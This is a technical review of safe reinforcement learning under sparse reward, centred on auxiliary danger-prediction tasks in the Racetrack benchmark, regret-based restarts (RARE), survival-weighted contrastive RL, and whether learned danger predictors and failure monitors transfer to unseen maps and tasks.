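Each agent trained on three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and River-deadend, in four modes that combined a random start or a normal start on the start line with motor noise on or off. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of up to 100 steps on the Barto maps and 40,000 episodes of up to 200 steps on River-deadend. Closheim repeated the training for each combination of six random seeds and four entropy weights, and kept 22 versions of the policy from every run. The five agents produced 10,560 policies per map. DQN, which used two update rates instead of four entropy weights, added 1,056 more per map.

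### Measuring a policy by simulation

To compare so many policies, Closheim used deep statistical model checking. Once a trained network chooses every action, only the start position and the motor noise are left to chance. The game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and a program can simulate it repeatedly and count the wins. The program continues until

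P(error > ε) < κ

where the error is the gap between the measured value and the true one. Closheim set κ to 0.05 and ε to 0.05 for the probability of reaching the goal, so the measured probability is within five percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. For the return, ε was 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, gives a number of races that is always enough for a probability:

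n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

The guarantee requires 738 races, however complicated the network is. A margin of one percentage point would require about 18,400. The guarantee applies only to one policy on one map with one way of choosing the start.

In these tests, each agent always took the action to which it assigned the highest probability. For every agent and mode, Closheim reported the policy with the highest measured probability of reaching the goal.

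### Results on three maps

The table shows how often the two agents with the danger task reached the goal, compared with the others.

| Map and start | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Barto-small, start line | always, like plain A2C and DQN | combined agent more often than DQN; danger-only agent never |
| Barto-small, random | always, like all the others | more often than DQN |
| Barto-big, start line | never, like all the others | never, like all the others |
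| Barto-big, random | less often than plain A2C and DQN | less often than plain A2C and DQN |
| River-deadend, start line | always, like all the others | less often than DQN, UNREAL and the replay agent |
| River-deadend, random | more often than plain A2C, less often than DQN | more often than plain A2C, less often than DQN |

Driving style differed most on Barto-small with noise and the car starting on the start line. Closheim ran 1,000 races with each agent's best policy and counted how often the car was in each zone. The combined agent was in the UCZ 78 times less often than plain A2C and 22 times less often than DQN. It took about nine more steps than plain A2C and stood still for almost three of them. It drove slowly and in straight lines, while plain A2C and DQN took a curved racing line towards the goal.

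The ratio of 78 is less precise than it sounds. Even if plain A2C had spent one step of every race in the UCZ, the combined agent would have spent only about 13 steps there in 1,000 races. With counts that small, a few unlucky races could change the ratio considerably.

Only the agent with both side tasks drove carefully in this mode, so the danger task alone does not fully explain the result. The danger-only agent never reached the goal, and the replay agent drove erratically.

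With random starts and noise on the same map, caution slowed the agent less. The combined agent was in DZ 1, where a single motor failure means a crash, 14 times less often than plain A2C and 6 times less often than DQN. It took about as many steps as the other A2C agents, though DQN needed 40% fewer. Both agents with the danger task also reached their best return after fewer training episodes than DQN. Without noise, the side tasks helped less, and plain A2C trained more reliably from the start line.

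On Barto-big, plain A2C and DQN did better from random starts than every agent with a side task, and UNREAL did worst. From the start line, no agent ever won. Their returns were all zero, so Closheim concludes that they had learned to stand still. Closheim suspects that the side tasks interfered with one another, and treats the map as an outlier. The analyses of learning speed and driving style exclude it, so they cover only the two maps where the danger task had some success.

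River-deadend gave mixed results. From random starts, the agents with the danger task won more often, earned more reward and learned faster than the other A2C agents, but DQN won nearly every race. From the start line with noise, UNREAL and the replay agent found an easy, low-risk route straight to the upper corners of the map. The agents with the danger task won significantly less often and probably missed this route. Closheim concludes that the task may keep an agent from recognising easy solutions.

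The danger-only agent ran out of time in nearly 40% of those races, while every other agent either won or crashed. With random starts and noise, plain A2C ran out of time in about 35% of races and the danger-only agent in about 5%. The danger task's effect on stalling therefore depended on the mode.

Stalling also distorts the zone counts. Closheim left timed-out races out of the counts but still divided by the total number of races, so an agent that stalls in 40% of races appears 40% less exposed to danger than it was in the races it finished.

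### Why a fast route can be worth the crashes

On noisy Barto-small, the combined agent reached the goal more often than DQN but earned a lower return. Discounting explains how both can be true. With a discount factor of 0.95, a certain win on the 21st step is worth 100 × 0.95²⁰, or 35.8. A win on the 12th step is worth 56.9, and a crash on the 12th step costs 11.4. If the faster route crashes with probability p, the two routes earn the same when

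56.9 × (1 − p) − 11.4 × p = 35.8

which gives p = 0.31. An agent that maximises its return should therefore take the 12-step route even if it crashes 30% of the time.

The general rule depends only on the number of steps saved, d, the discount factor γ and the crash penalty C:

p = (1 − γᵈ) / (1 + C/100)

This assumes that a crash comes as late in the race as a win would. If the car crashed on the sixth step instead, the tolerable risk in the example would fall slightly, to 29%. The table gives the risk at which a fast route earns as much as a guaranteed win on a slower route.

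| Steps saved | γ = 0.95, C = 20 | γ = 0.95, C = 100 | γ = 0.99, C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 30.8% | 18.5% | 7.2% |

DQN's riskier driving was therefore a reasonable response to its reward. The danger task doesn't change the reward, so it can't have made slow driving more rewarding. If anything, the combined agent had learned a policy that was worse by its own reward but better for someone who mainly wants to avoid crashes. The combined agent improved on plain A2C in both reward and crash avoidance, since it received more reward despite taking about nine more steps. If those extra steps are typical of the races it won, plain A2C must have crashed in at least roughly three in ten races.

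A designer can reduce crashes more directly by changing the reward or the discount factor. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 reduces the tolerable risk more than a fivefold crash penalty does.

The same arithmetic explains why agents park. A parked car earns 0, and a car that crashes on its tenth step loses 12.6. If a win takes 15 steps, driving is better than parking once the car wins 21% of its attempts. If a win takes 40 steps, it is worth only 13.5, and the car must win 48% of the time. An agent that has never won has no reason to expect either rate, so standing still looks best. Predicting crashes can reduce the losses from attempts, but it gives little information about where the goal is. The overcautious robot in Island Navigation, which moved back and forth near its start, had the same problem.

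A higher discount factor also lowers the required success rate. With γ = 0.99, the 40-step win is worth 67.6 and the required rate is about 21%.

### Best policies and typical ones

For each mode, Closheim chose the best of 528 candidate policies for an A2C agent and the best of 264 for DQN. Choosing the highest measurement inflates the result. If all 528 policies had a true win rate of 90% and the program simulated 738 races for each, the best would appear to win about 93%. A larger concern is that the best of 24 training runs is a poor guide to what a designer would get from one.

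Closheim's measure of robustness comes closer to answering that question. It is the share of the six seeds, at the best entropy weight, that produced a policy able to win at least half its races. The danger task did well by this measure with noise on Barto-small and with random starts on River-deadend. But with only six runs per agent, large differences can arise by chance. If two equally reliable agents have nine successes between them in twelve runs, one will have six and the other three about 18% of the time.

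The comparison with UNREAL has other weaknesses. Closheim replaced pixel control with input prediction and gave it a weight of 1, although Jaderberg and colleagues had kept the weight of pixel control at 0.1 or less. The program also skipped reward prediction when the replay buffer held too few non-zero rewards. An agent that stands still until time runs out collects none, so this side task stops when the agent most needs help, while the danger task still has a label for every action. UNREAL's poor results therefore don't show that side tasks without simulator labels are useless in Racetrack.

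Because the danger task gave the agent extra information, the experiment supports only the conclusion that simulator labels about danger helped an untuned A2C agent on two maps, mostly with noise or random starts. The experiment doesn't show which of the two merged predictions helped, or whether the task would improve a stronger algorithm. Closheim suggests adding the task to DQN, which would be a more demanding test because DQN beat the A2C agents in most modes.

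Two later works from Saarland University also deal with safety under sparse reward, but neither cites Closheim's thesis or repeats its experiment.

### RARE: restarting where the agent could do better

Instead of relying on random starts, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, create useful starting states automatically. Their method, RARE, looks for states with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable result and what the current policy achieves. It works in a cycle:

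1. The agent trains for 10,000 episodes. The program saves states that look informative, either because the network's value estimates change abruptly there or because the agent has rarely seen such states.
2. The program reduces this archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another.
3. It uses statistical model checking to measure how well the current policy does from each state.
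4. It estimates the regret of each state and directs more training to states where the regret is high.

One version, RAREID, starts more episodes in high-regret states. The other, RAREPR, starts from archived states without favouring any of them, but replays experience from high-regret starts more often.

The noisy corridor shows why regret is more useful here than the failure rate. Under the best policy, a car at speed 4 has a 66% chance of stopping with 6 free cells ahead and a 95% chance with 10. If the current policy stops 60% of the time from both states, the failure rates are equal, but the regret is 6 percentage points with 6 free cells and 35 with 10. RARE therefore concentrates on the second state, where the agent has more to learn. Regret is zero for a doomed car, because no policy could do better, so in principle it separates doomed states from badly handled ones, which a record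 of crashes alone cannot do.

In practice, the program doesn't know the best achievable result, so it uses the best result that it has measured earlier in nearby states:

estimated regret = best earlier result nearby − current result

If no nearby state has been measured, the method assumes a perfect result of 1, which encourages the agent to try new states. The regret estimate can go wrong after the first measurement. If the policy fails every time in that measurement, and no nearby state does better, the best earlier result becomes 0. At the next measurement, a state that the agent could learn to handle then has an estimated regret of 0, the same as a state where failure is unavoidable. A minimum priority keeps states with an estimated regret of 0 in training.

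On one Racetrack map, Gros and colleagues found that DQN reached the goal with probability 0.50 and RARE with probability 0.74. Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited states, reached it with probability 0.65. RARE did about as well as DQN on the River-deadend map and better than both DQN and Go-Explore on two larger maps, Maze and Hansen-bigger. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, DQN never found the goal. Go-Explore did, but RARE reached it more often. These averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal, so they overstate how well an unreliable method does in a typical run.

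A further test used only the measured performance, without the regret estimate. On a map with a narrow alley where even good drivers often crash, the agent spent too much of its training in the alley. With the regret estimate, it practised there enough to learn the route, moved on when more practice could no longer help, and reached the goal more often.

Unlike a safety filter, RARE deliberately puts the agent in danger. This is reasonable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. RARE's measurements also require a lot of simulation. At a margin of five percentage points, Hoeffding's bound allows up to 738 races per state, or about 111,000 for the 151 archived states on Maze, compared with only 10,000 training episodes between measurements. The comparison with DQN gives both methods the same number of training episodes but doesn't count the measurement races, so RARE, like Closheim's danger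 task, has an information advantage.

### RARE with continuous controls

Racetrack has nine possible actions, but a real vehicle can steer and brake by any amount. In *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) added RARE to PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms for problems with continuous actions, and tested it on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with hazards.

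In the sparse-reward version, the robot earned 5 for each goal it reached, and a new goal then appeared. It lost 2.5 if it touched a hazard, which also ended the episode. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table gives some of the results on the hardest level, with one training run per method. The last column follows from the other figures and the reward rules.

| Robot | Method | Return | Runs without a crash | Goals per run |
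|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PPO | 1.30 | 85% | 0.3 |
| Car | PPO with RAREID | 5.58 | 36% | 1.4 |
| Point | SAC | 5.86 | 71% | 1.3 |
| Point | SAC with RAREID | 5.85 | 70% | 1.3 |
| Point | SAC with RAREPR | 5.33 | 62% | 1.3 |

The PPO car crashed much more often when trained with RARE. The plain PPO car reached a goal in at most about a third of its runs, and Scherer suspects that it survived mainly because it did little. Both cars crashed about 0.45 times per goal, so the car trained with RARE may have been no less safe per goal reached. The close match could be a coincidence, because the measured return could be off by 1 and the survival rate by ten percentage points.

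The size of the goal reward mattered as well. When Scherer reduced it from 5 to 1, every method had a negative average return on the hardest level. At that reward, a robot that crashes 0.45 times per goal earns about 2.2 points from goals for every crash. This is less than the 2.5-point crash penalty, so the robot would do better to stay where it is.

RARE didn't help everywhere. On the easier level, the car earned 64.3 with plain SAC, 56.0 with RAREID and 47.1 with RAREPR. One weakness is that the archive sorts states by the robot's position, but the hazards in this task move between runs, so the same position can be safe in one run and dangerous in the next.

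Scherer had time to run five seeds on only one task, a different one in which the robot drove in a circle between walls and reward was frequent. With one wall on each side, RARE made the PPO car slightly less safe on average but much more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of its survival probability from 0.22 to 0.06. With four walls, the point robot survived almost every run with plain SAC but considerably fewer with either version of RARE. These results suggest that RARE can help in continuous tasks, but the sparse-reward results come from single runs.

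### Safe-CRL: counting how long the agent survives

A third way to handle sparse reward is to learn from goals the agent reached by accident. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as part of its input. After each run, the algorithm treats the places the agent reached as if they had been its goals, so even a run that missed its assigned goal provides training data. A network learns to give an action a high score for a goal if similar actions have led there.

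In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that this method has a flaw when failure ends a run. Suppose two actions both take a robot to its goal, but the robot falls within a few steps after one and stays upright after the other. The algorithm picks destinations only from the part of the run before the fall, so it gives both actions similar credit. Early in training, when most runs end in a fall, it can keep reinforcing the behaviour that causes the falls.

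Their correction, Safe-CRL, uses a quantity called the survival mass. If a run continues for L steps before failure, its survival mass is

Z = 1 − γᴸ

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. A small network learns to predict the average Z for each action in each state. The only feedback it needs is whether the run ended in failure. For each training example, the program draws a random number of steps, with larger numbers less likely, and labels the example 1 if the agent was still safe after that many steps and 0 if it had failed.

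The policy then maximises

corrected score = original score + log Z

The original score is the logarithm of the likelihood of reaching the goal, so adding log Z is equivalent to multiplying that likelihood by the survival mass Z. If one action has half the survival mass of another, it must be twice as likely to reach the goal to score the same. The method also gives short runs less weight when training the scoring network.

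Safe-CRL therefore uses a danger prediction. Apart from a factor of γ, 1 − Z is the discounted risk estimated by Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, and both depend on the policies that produced the data. A safety critic rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold, while Safe-CRL weighs danger against progress towards the goal and needs no threshold.

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on 12 simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The robots included a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The table shows results for five of the tasks, with the uncorrected method first.

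| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived, out of 1,000 | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Survival and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The robots slowed down or took detours to pass hazards, and the humanoid learned to recover from near-falls. Most of the gain came from adding log Z to the score. In a test with smaller networks on Humanoid Goal, adding log Z alone raised the time at the goal from 14 steps to 289, while reweighting the short runs alone raised it to 28.

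However, the share of runs that reached the goal fell in five of the 12 tasks, by up to about 11 percentage points. All five used the ant, which already reached its goal fairly often without the correction. The humanoid, which had usually fallen early, reached its goal more often in every task. Caution seems to help most when falling is what keeps the agent from its goal, and otherwise it can make the agent reach the goal less often.

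The comparison also favours Safe-CRL in some ways. The uncorrected method doesn't use the failure signal as a training label, so the results show that using the signal helps, but not that Safe-CRL uses it better than a penalty or a filter would. The researchers also made the floor slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints, which made falls more likely.

Racetrack would probably benefit less, because a race ends as soon as the car reaches the goal, after which the car faces no further danger. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in the Car Goal task, where Safe-CRL increased survival time by 18% when a new goal appeared after each success, but by only 2% when the goal stayed fixed.

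Safe-CRL also does not improve how the agent explores. In some tasks, the robots succeeded much more often in one direction than in the opposite one, even when both were equally difficult. The agent can learn well from goals it reaches by accident only if it reaches a variety of places, and a car that has learned to stand still, as on Barto-big, stays in one place.

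## Whether danger predictions hold on unseen maps

A program can compute the dangerous states of a fixed map once and then look them up. A learned predictor is useful for maps that nobody has analysed in advance, but Closheim trained and tested every agent on the same three maps. The tests measured only how the car drove, and the thesis doesn't report how often the danger outputs were right, even on those maps. The results therefore don't show whether the network learned the two zones, let alone whether it would recognise them on new maps.

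The network may not predict danger correctly on unseen maps, because two of its fifteen inputs are the car's absolute position. On a single map, a network can score perfectly by memorising that a car in column 12 and row 4 is in danger at speed 5, without learning anything about walls. A network that has done this will give the same predictions after the walls are moved.

### Two rooms with identical inputs

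Removing the position from the inputs would prevent this kind of memorising, but the network would still have incomplete information about the walls. Its only inputs about walls are eight distances from the car, measured along the rows, columns and diagonals, so anything between those lines is missing.

A car is at the centre of a square room, with 20 free cells between it and the wall in each of the eight directions. Its velocity is (5, 2), so it moves 5 cells right and 2 cells up per step, and the goal is somewhere to its left. A second room is identical except for three extra wall cells, which are 4 columns to the right of the car and 1, 2 and 3 rows above it.

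The horizontal line from the car passes just below these three cells, and the diagonal passes just above them, so all eight distances are the same in both rooms. The position, the velocity and the distances to the goal are also the same, but the correct labels are very different.

| | Empty room | Room with three extra wall cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen inputs | identical | identical |
| Can the car stop if the motor works? | yes, after 10 cells | no |
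| UCZ degree | none | 1 |
| DZ degree | 5 | 1 |

In the second room, the nine accelerations give the car a speed of 4, 5 or 6 to the right and 1, 2 or 3 upwards. Under Racetrack's rounding rule, each of the nine resulting lines passes through one of the three wall cells, so the car must crash on its next move. A network that receives only these fifteen numbers therefore cannot predict correctly in both rooms.

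Closheim's training labels describe the state after an action, so they conflict one move earlier. The two rooms also give identical inputs at that point, but the label for coasting is 5 in the empty room and 0 in the other room. If both rooms are equally common in training, a network that minimises squared error will predict 2.5.

The eight lines miss a larger share of the cells farther from the car. A square ring d cells away contains 8d cells, and the lines cross 8 of them, which is a quarter of the cells at distance 4 and a tenth at distance 10. The input therefore contains the least information about distant walls, which a fast car most needs to detect. Long, unbroken walls will usually cross at least one of the lines, so the problem is probably worse on maps with isolated obstacles than on ordinary race tracks.

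### Early tests on new grids and game levels

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents can avoid a familiar danger on unfamiliar maps. Each map was a 5 × 5 grid with walls, one goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, touching the lava gave −1, and either ended the episode. They trained deep Q-learning agents on up to 1,000 grids and tested them on new ones. Even with 1,000 training grids, agents that performed perfectly in training sometimes walked into the lava on new grids.

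Kenton and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first was a blocker, a classifier that learned from the training runs which actions had ended in lava. If it rated the agent's chosen action too dangerous, the agent tried its next best action, and the episode ended if no action passed. The second was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks whose action values the agent averaged. In one example, the agent would have walked into the lava if it had used a single network of the nine, but it avoided the lava by using the average.

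Both remedies reduced the number of catastrophes, even with few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, agents that used the blocker solved fewer new grids than plain agents did, possibly because of false alarms.

This blocker recognises only the final action before a catastrophe. That is enough in a grid world where the agent moves one cell at a time and can always stop, but not in CoinRun, the platform game that Kenton and colleagues tried next. There, an agent that jumps towards lava is in an unavoidable-violation state as soon as it takes off, because it can't change course in the air and falls in a few steps later.

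OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. On new levels, combining the five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. The group suspects that an ensemble can make an agent's actions inconsistent from one step to the next. This does no harm in the grid world, but it may in CoinRun, where the agent has momentum.

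The ensemble was more useful for raising an alarm. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state, and Kenton and colleagues combined the average μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates into one score:

U = αμ + βσ

Kenton and colleagues tested this score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement σ made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less for agents trained on more levels and for predictions 10 steps ahead, which were much harder with or without it. They suggest that such an alarm could summon a human. But the alarm is most reliable one step ahead, when an agent that has jumped and is about to land in lava is already in the air, so it would usually come too late for anyone to help.

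*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) transfers a danger detector from one grid to three others. The agent spent 4,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with one obstacle moving up and down. The researchers marked the states from which it had hit the obstacle within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise them. These labels show where a collision was possible under the agent's policy, which was largely random at this stage.

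The detector then ran on three random 15 × 15 grids, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked cells. Whenever it raised an alarm, a hand-written policy took over and either waited or stepped out of the obstacle's way. Agents learning these new tasks with the detector had far fewer collisions than agents that explored freely.

The detector had a good chance of transferring to unseen maps because its inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and the obstacle were facing. These inputs do not depend on the agent's position on the grid, and the obstacle moves the same way on every grid. The fall in collisions shows that the detector and the hand-written policy worked well together, but it does not show how many dangerous states the detector missed.

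During pre-training, the detector had 92% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.83 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous states that the detector catches. If missed dangers and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.83 would mean that the detector missed 17% of the dangerous states, despite its high accuracy.

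### Driving on held-out maps

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) takes its danger signal from CLIP, a network trained on general images and captions rather than on the training maps. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a sentence. At each step, the program compares the camera image with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A close match raises the penalty for unsafe driving during training, before a collision has happened. The program also gives a reward when the image matches descriptions of good driving.

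The table compares this method with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that raises its safety penalty only after the agent has exceeded a cost limit. It shows the share of held-out test episodes that ended in a catastrophe, meaning their safety cost was more than four times the limit.

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | With the image-based danger signal |
|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne, hardest level | 2% | 8% |
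| Bullet car task | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| MetaDrive Easy | 30% | 35% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41% | 26% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33% | 31% |

In the first row, the agent without the danger signal has the lower catastrophe rate because it barely moved on the held-out maps, where its average return was about 0.10. Its return was also low in training, at 0.7 against 31.8 for the agent with the signal.

Only the difference on MetaDrive Medium is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 26 percentage points. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the improvement to merging traffic, which is visible for several steps before a collision. On MetaDrive Easy, the camera rarely showed a collision coming, and even a danger signal that works on any map can't predict a collision with something outside the camera's view.

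The first held-out maps turned out not to be new. MetaDrive chooses a map by dividing the random seed by the number of available maps and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 maps, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 gave maps 0 to 19, which the agents had already seen in training. Both methods then had catastrophe rates of about 40%.

Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of maps to 10,000 and report that the test maps were then unseen. But the same formula still gives maps 0 to 19 for seeds 10,000 to 10,019. These maps are new only if training on the larger set never reached them. That may well be true, and it is easy to check by comparing the layouts.

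Other driving and walking experiments give mixed evidence on transfer. Vamsi and colleagues' obstacle filter worked well on new track layouts, but they trained it on states around a single obstacle, so the network had no complete track to memorise. Ju and colleagues' receding-horizon critic missed about twice as large a share of falls on uneven terrain as on the flat ground where it had trained.

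### Robot arms on new tasks

*ReAP* tests how well failure monitors transfer between tasks rather than maps. In the main test, the training data covered all ten tasks of a standard robot-arm benchmark. A second test left three tasks out of training and measured how well several monitors recognised failures on them.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs the monitor flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

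| Monitor | All ten tasks in training | Three unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.770 | 0.677 |
| FIPER | 0.808 | 0.600 |
| RND | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.687 | 0.653 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.528 | 0.632 |
| LogpZO | 0.531 | 0.592 |

FIPER, the best monitor on familiar tasks, came second to last on the unseen ones. ReAP lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The two monitors that did little better than guessing on familiar tasks improved on the unseen ones, which suggests the three unseen tasks may not have been equally hard for every method. The differences on unseen tasks are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was ±0.07 for ReAP.

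The researchers set each alarm threshold using runs of the unseen tasks, which a robot meeting a new task for the first time would not have. The result therefore shows how well the monitors ranked risk on new tasks, but not how well they would have done with thresholds set beforehand.

Changing the policy can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained ReAP on runs of one robot-arm policy and tested it on another, balanced accuracy fell from 0.865 to 0.818 in one direction and from 0.770 to 0.676 in the other. The tasks were the same, so the losses came from the change of policy. The danger model that Mani and colleagues moved to a new task also ended up less useful than one trained on that task.

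### Depth measurements in unfamiliar buildings

The alternative to a learned predictor is to measure the danger directly. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six agents on 1,839 episodes from a set reserved for unseen environments. The agents move through simulated copies of real buildings by following spoken-style directions, such as to go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table.

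The experiments tested which signals could predict, at each decision, a collision within the next three actions. One was the clearance that a depth camera measures around the spot where the next step would end. Others came from the agent's policy, such as the policy's uncertainty about the chosen action. A third kind recorded whether the agent had already been blocked in the same place.

Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a decision just before a collision as more dangerous than a safe decision, so 0.5 means guessing. The record of earlier collisions scored between 0.86 and 0.98, because agents often pushed against the same wall repeatedly, but it can't predict the first collision at a new spot. For first collisions, depth scored between 0.71 and 0.85, and the policy signals scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

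This is good evidence for giving an agent local geometry, but it doesn't show that a trained danger predictor transfers. The program calculates the clearance from the camera image with a fixed formula, so it has no learned component that could forget or memorise anything. The task is also easier than Racetrack in one respect, because these agents have no momentum and a short clearance test covers the whole next step.

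Pham and colleagues then built a guard that rejects a forward step if the clearance is under 5 centimetres or the agent has been blocked there before. It turns the agent towards free space, moves it one step and hands back control. In a simulator that stops agents at walls, the guard reduced the number of steps in which the agent hit something by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points. The same settings also worked on a second dataset with a different camera and robot size.

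The guard still missed many collisions. It raised the share of episodes in which one agent reached the goal without touching anything from 29% to 39%. When the researchers replaced both signals with perfect knowledge of where the agent could move, the share was 61%. The escape manoeuvre was the same in both cases, so the 22-point gap came from prediction. The depth camera can't detect some boundaries in the simulated buildings because they have no visible surface.

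### What each remedy assumes

Training on many random maps makes memorising harder. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 grid worlds. This approach relies on future maps resembling the random ones. A network trained on maps with wide bends may have learned that bends are wide, and more maps from the same generator won't correct that. Labelling extra maps in Racetrack takes little computation. The backward computation takes about 2 million simulated moves per map, or about 20 billion for 10,000 maps.

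Training on more maps can't help the network tell apart the two rooms with identical inputs. For that, the input must give a better view of the surroundings. Racetrack already provides an image of the map that shows the walls, the car and the goal, with the velocity given separately. Closheim did not use this image, to keep the network simple and comparable with Gros's.

A small window around the car would also work for the nearest dangers, and it would leave out the car's absolute position. If the larger component of the car's velocity is v, a window that reaches v + 1 cells in every direction contains every cell the car could touch on its next move, which is enough to determine UCZ 1. When v is 5, the window has 13 × 13 cells. DZ 3 requires 3v cells in the direction of travel, and a higher UCZ degree can require more, so a small window is enough only when the relevant danger is close.

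Ensemble methods depend on networks disagreeing where they are likely to be wrong. Networks often disagree on inputs unlike the training data, because training has not forced them to agree on those inputs. The safety filter in Dyna-SAuR relies on this disagreement.

But networks trained on both of the earlier rooms would all predict about 2.5 for coasting, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable. An ensemble can reveal a lack of training data, but not information missing from the input. If every part of a new map is unfamiliar, a filter that forbids uncertain states may leave the agent with no permitted moves.

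A program can also test directly whether an input is unfamiliar. Random network distillation, the RND method in the ReAP comparison, trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on inputs like those in its training data and usually poor on others, so a large error signals an unfamiliar input. Using this error as a danger alarm assumes that unfamiliar situations are dangerous and familiar ones are safe.

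Tetteh and Fleming tested that assumption by replacing their image-based signal with RND's measure of novelty. The agents earned almost no reward, and all three training runs on each of two levels exceeded the cost limit. The copying network had learned the car's sensor readings so well that hardly any registered as new. But a familiar situation can still be dangerous, as when the car speeds towards a wall it has already hit many times.

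Calibration on held-out data addresses the separate problem of where to set the alarm threshold. FIPER, a 2025 monitor that combines the novelty of what the robot observes with uncertainty about its actions, sets its thresholds using successful runs that it did not train on. Suppose a designer has 50 such runs and wants false alarms in at most 10% of future successful runs. In the basic method, the designer records the highest risk score in each run and uses the 46th lowest of the 50 scores as the threshold. The next successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, and only the top 5 places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or about 9.8%.

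This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. A predictor that gives every state the same score would satisfy it and never raise an alarm. To limit missed alarms, the designer would also need held-out failures. The guarantee also requires the new runs to come from the same mixture of situations as the held-out runs. For Racetrack, that means holding out whole maps, because the designer could learn very little about other maps from thousands of states on a single map.

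A detector's accuracy can also depend on whether its thresholds are set separately for each step or for the run as a whole. *ReAP* compares the two approaches. On one robot policy, the same detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.618 with per-step thresholds and 0.744 with whole-run thresholds. A monitor checks a run many times, so a small chance of a false alarm at each check adds up.

### A test with exact labels

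In Racetrack, the backward computation gives the correct label for every state of any new map, so a program can compare each label with the network's prediction and count exactly how often the network is wrong. Robotics researchers can't measure a predictor's errors this exactly, because they rarely know whether a failure was unavoidable.

A convincing test would use at least 1,000 random maps for training, a few hundred others for setting thresholds and a few hundred more for the final measurement. Barto-small, Barto-big and River-deadend could serve as a further test, because people designed them and a random generator would be unlikely to produce similar maps. The program should compare the layouts themselves across the sets, to avoid the kind of overlap that Tetteh and Fleming found.

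Four predictors would separate the possible causes of failure:

- a network with Closheim's fifteen inputs
- the same network without the absolute position
- a network that receives a window of cells around the car and its velocity
- a fixed rule that marks a state as dangerous if the nearest wall distance in the direction of travel is shorter than the stopping distance

If the first network does much worse on new maps than the second, the cause is memorised positions. If the third does better than the second, the eight distances omit important information. The fixed rule serves the same purpose as the depth measurement in the study by Pham and colleagues. A learned predictor that can't outperform this rule isn't worth training.

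Before training, the program can calculate how many errors the inputs make unavoidable. It groups all states, across all maps, that have identical inputs when position is left out. If a group contains seven doomed states and three viable ones, a predictor with those inputs must get at least three of the ten wrong. Training cannot reduce the total number of errors below the sum of these minimums.

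The results should give missed alarms and false alarms separately, because dangerous states may be rare. Suppose that 3% of 100,000 test states are doomed. A predictor that never raises an alarm is 97% accurate but misses all 3,000. One that misses 1% of doomed states and raises false alarms on 5% of viable states catches 2,970 doomed states but also flags 4,850 viable ones, so most of its alarms are false. The results should also give these counts for the states that trained agents visit, and for each speed, since Closheim's inputs are likely to be least adequate for fast cars.

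The test should measure driving separately by recording wins, crashes and races that run out of time. Otherwise, a car that stays on the start line could look safe because it never crashes.

How low must the miss rate be? Suppose that during a race the car passes through 20 states in which some action would make a crash unavoidable, and that the predictor has a 1% chance of missing the danger in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

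1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. The table gives the same figure for other miss rates. The last column shows how many independent dangerous states a predictor would have to get right, without a single miss, to establish with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than the one in the first column.

| Miss rate per state | Chance of at least one miss in 20 states | States needed without a miss |
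|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5,990 |

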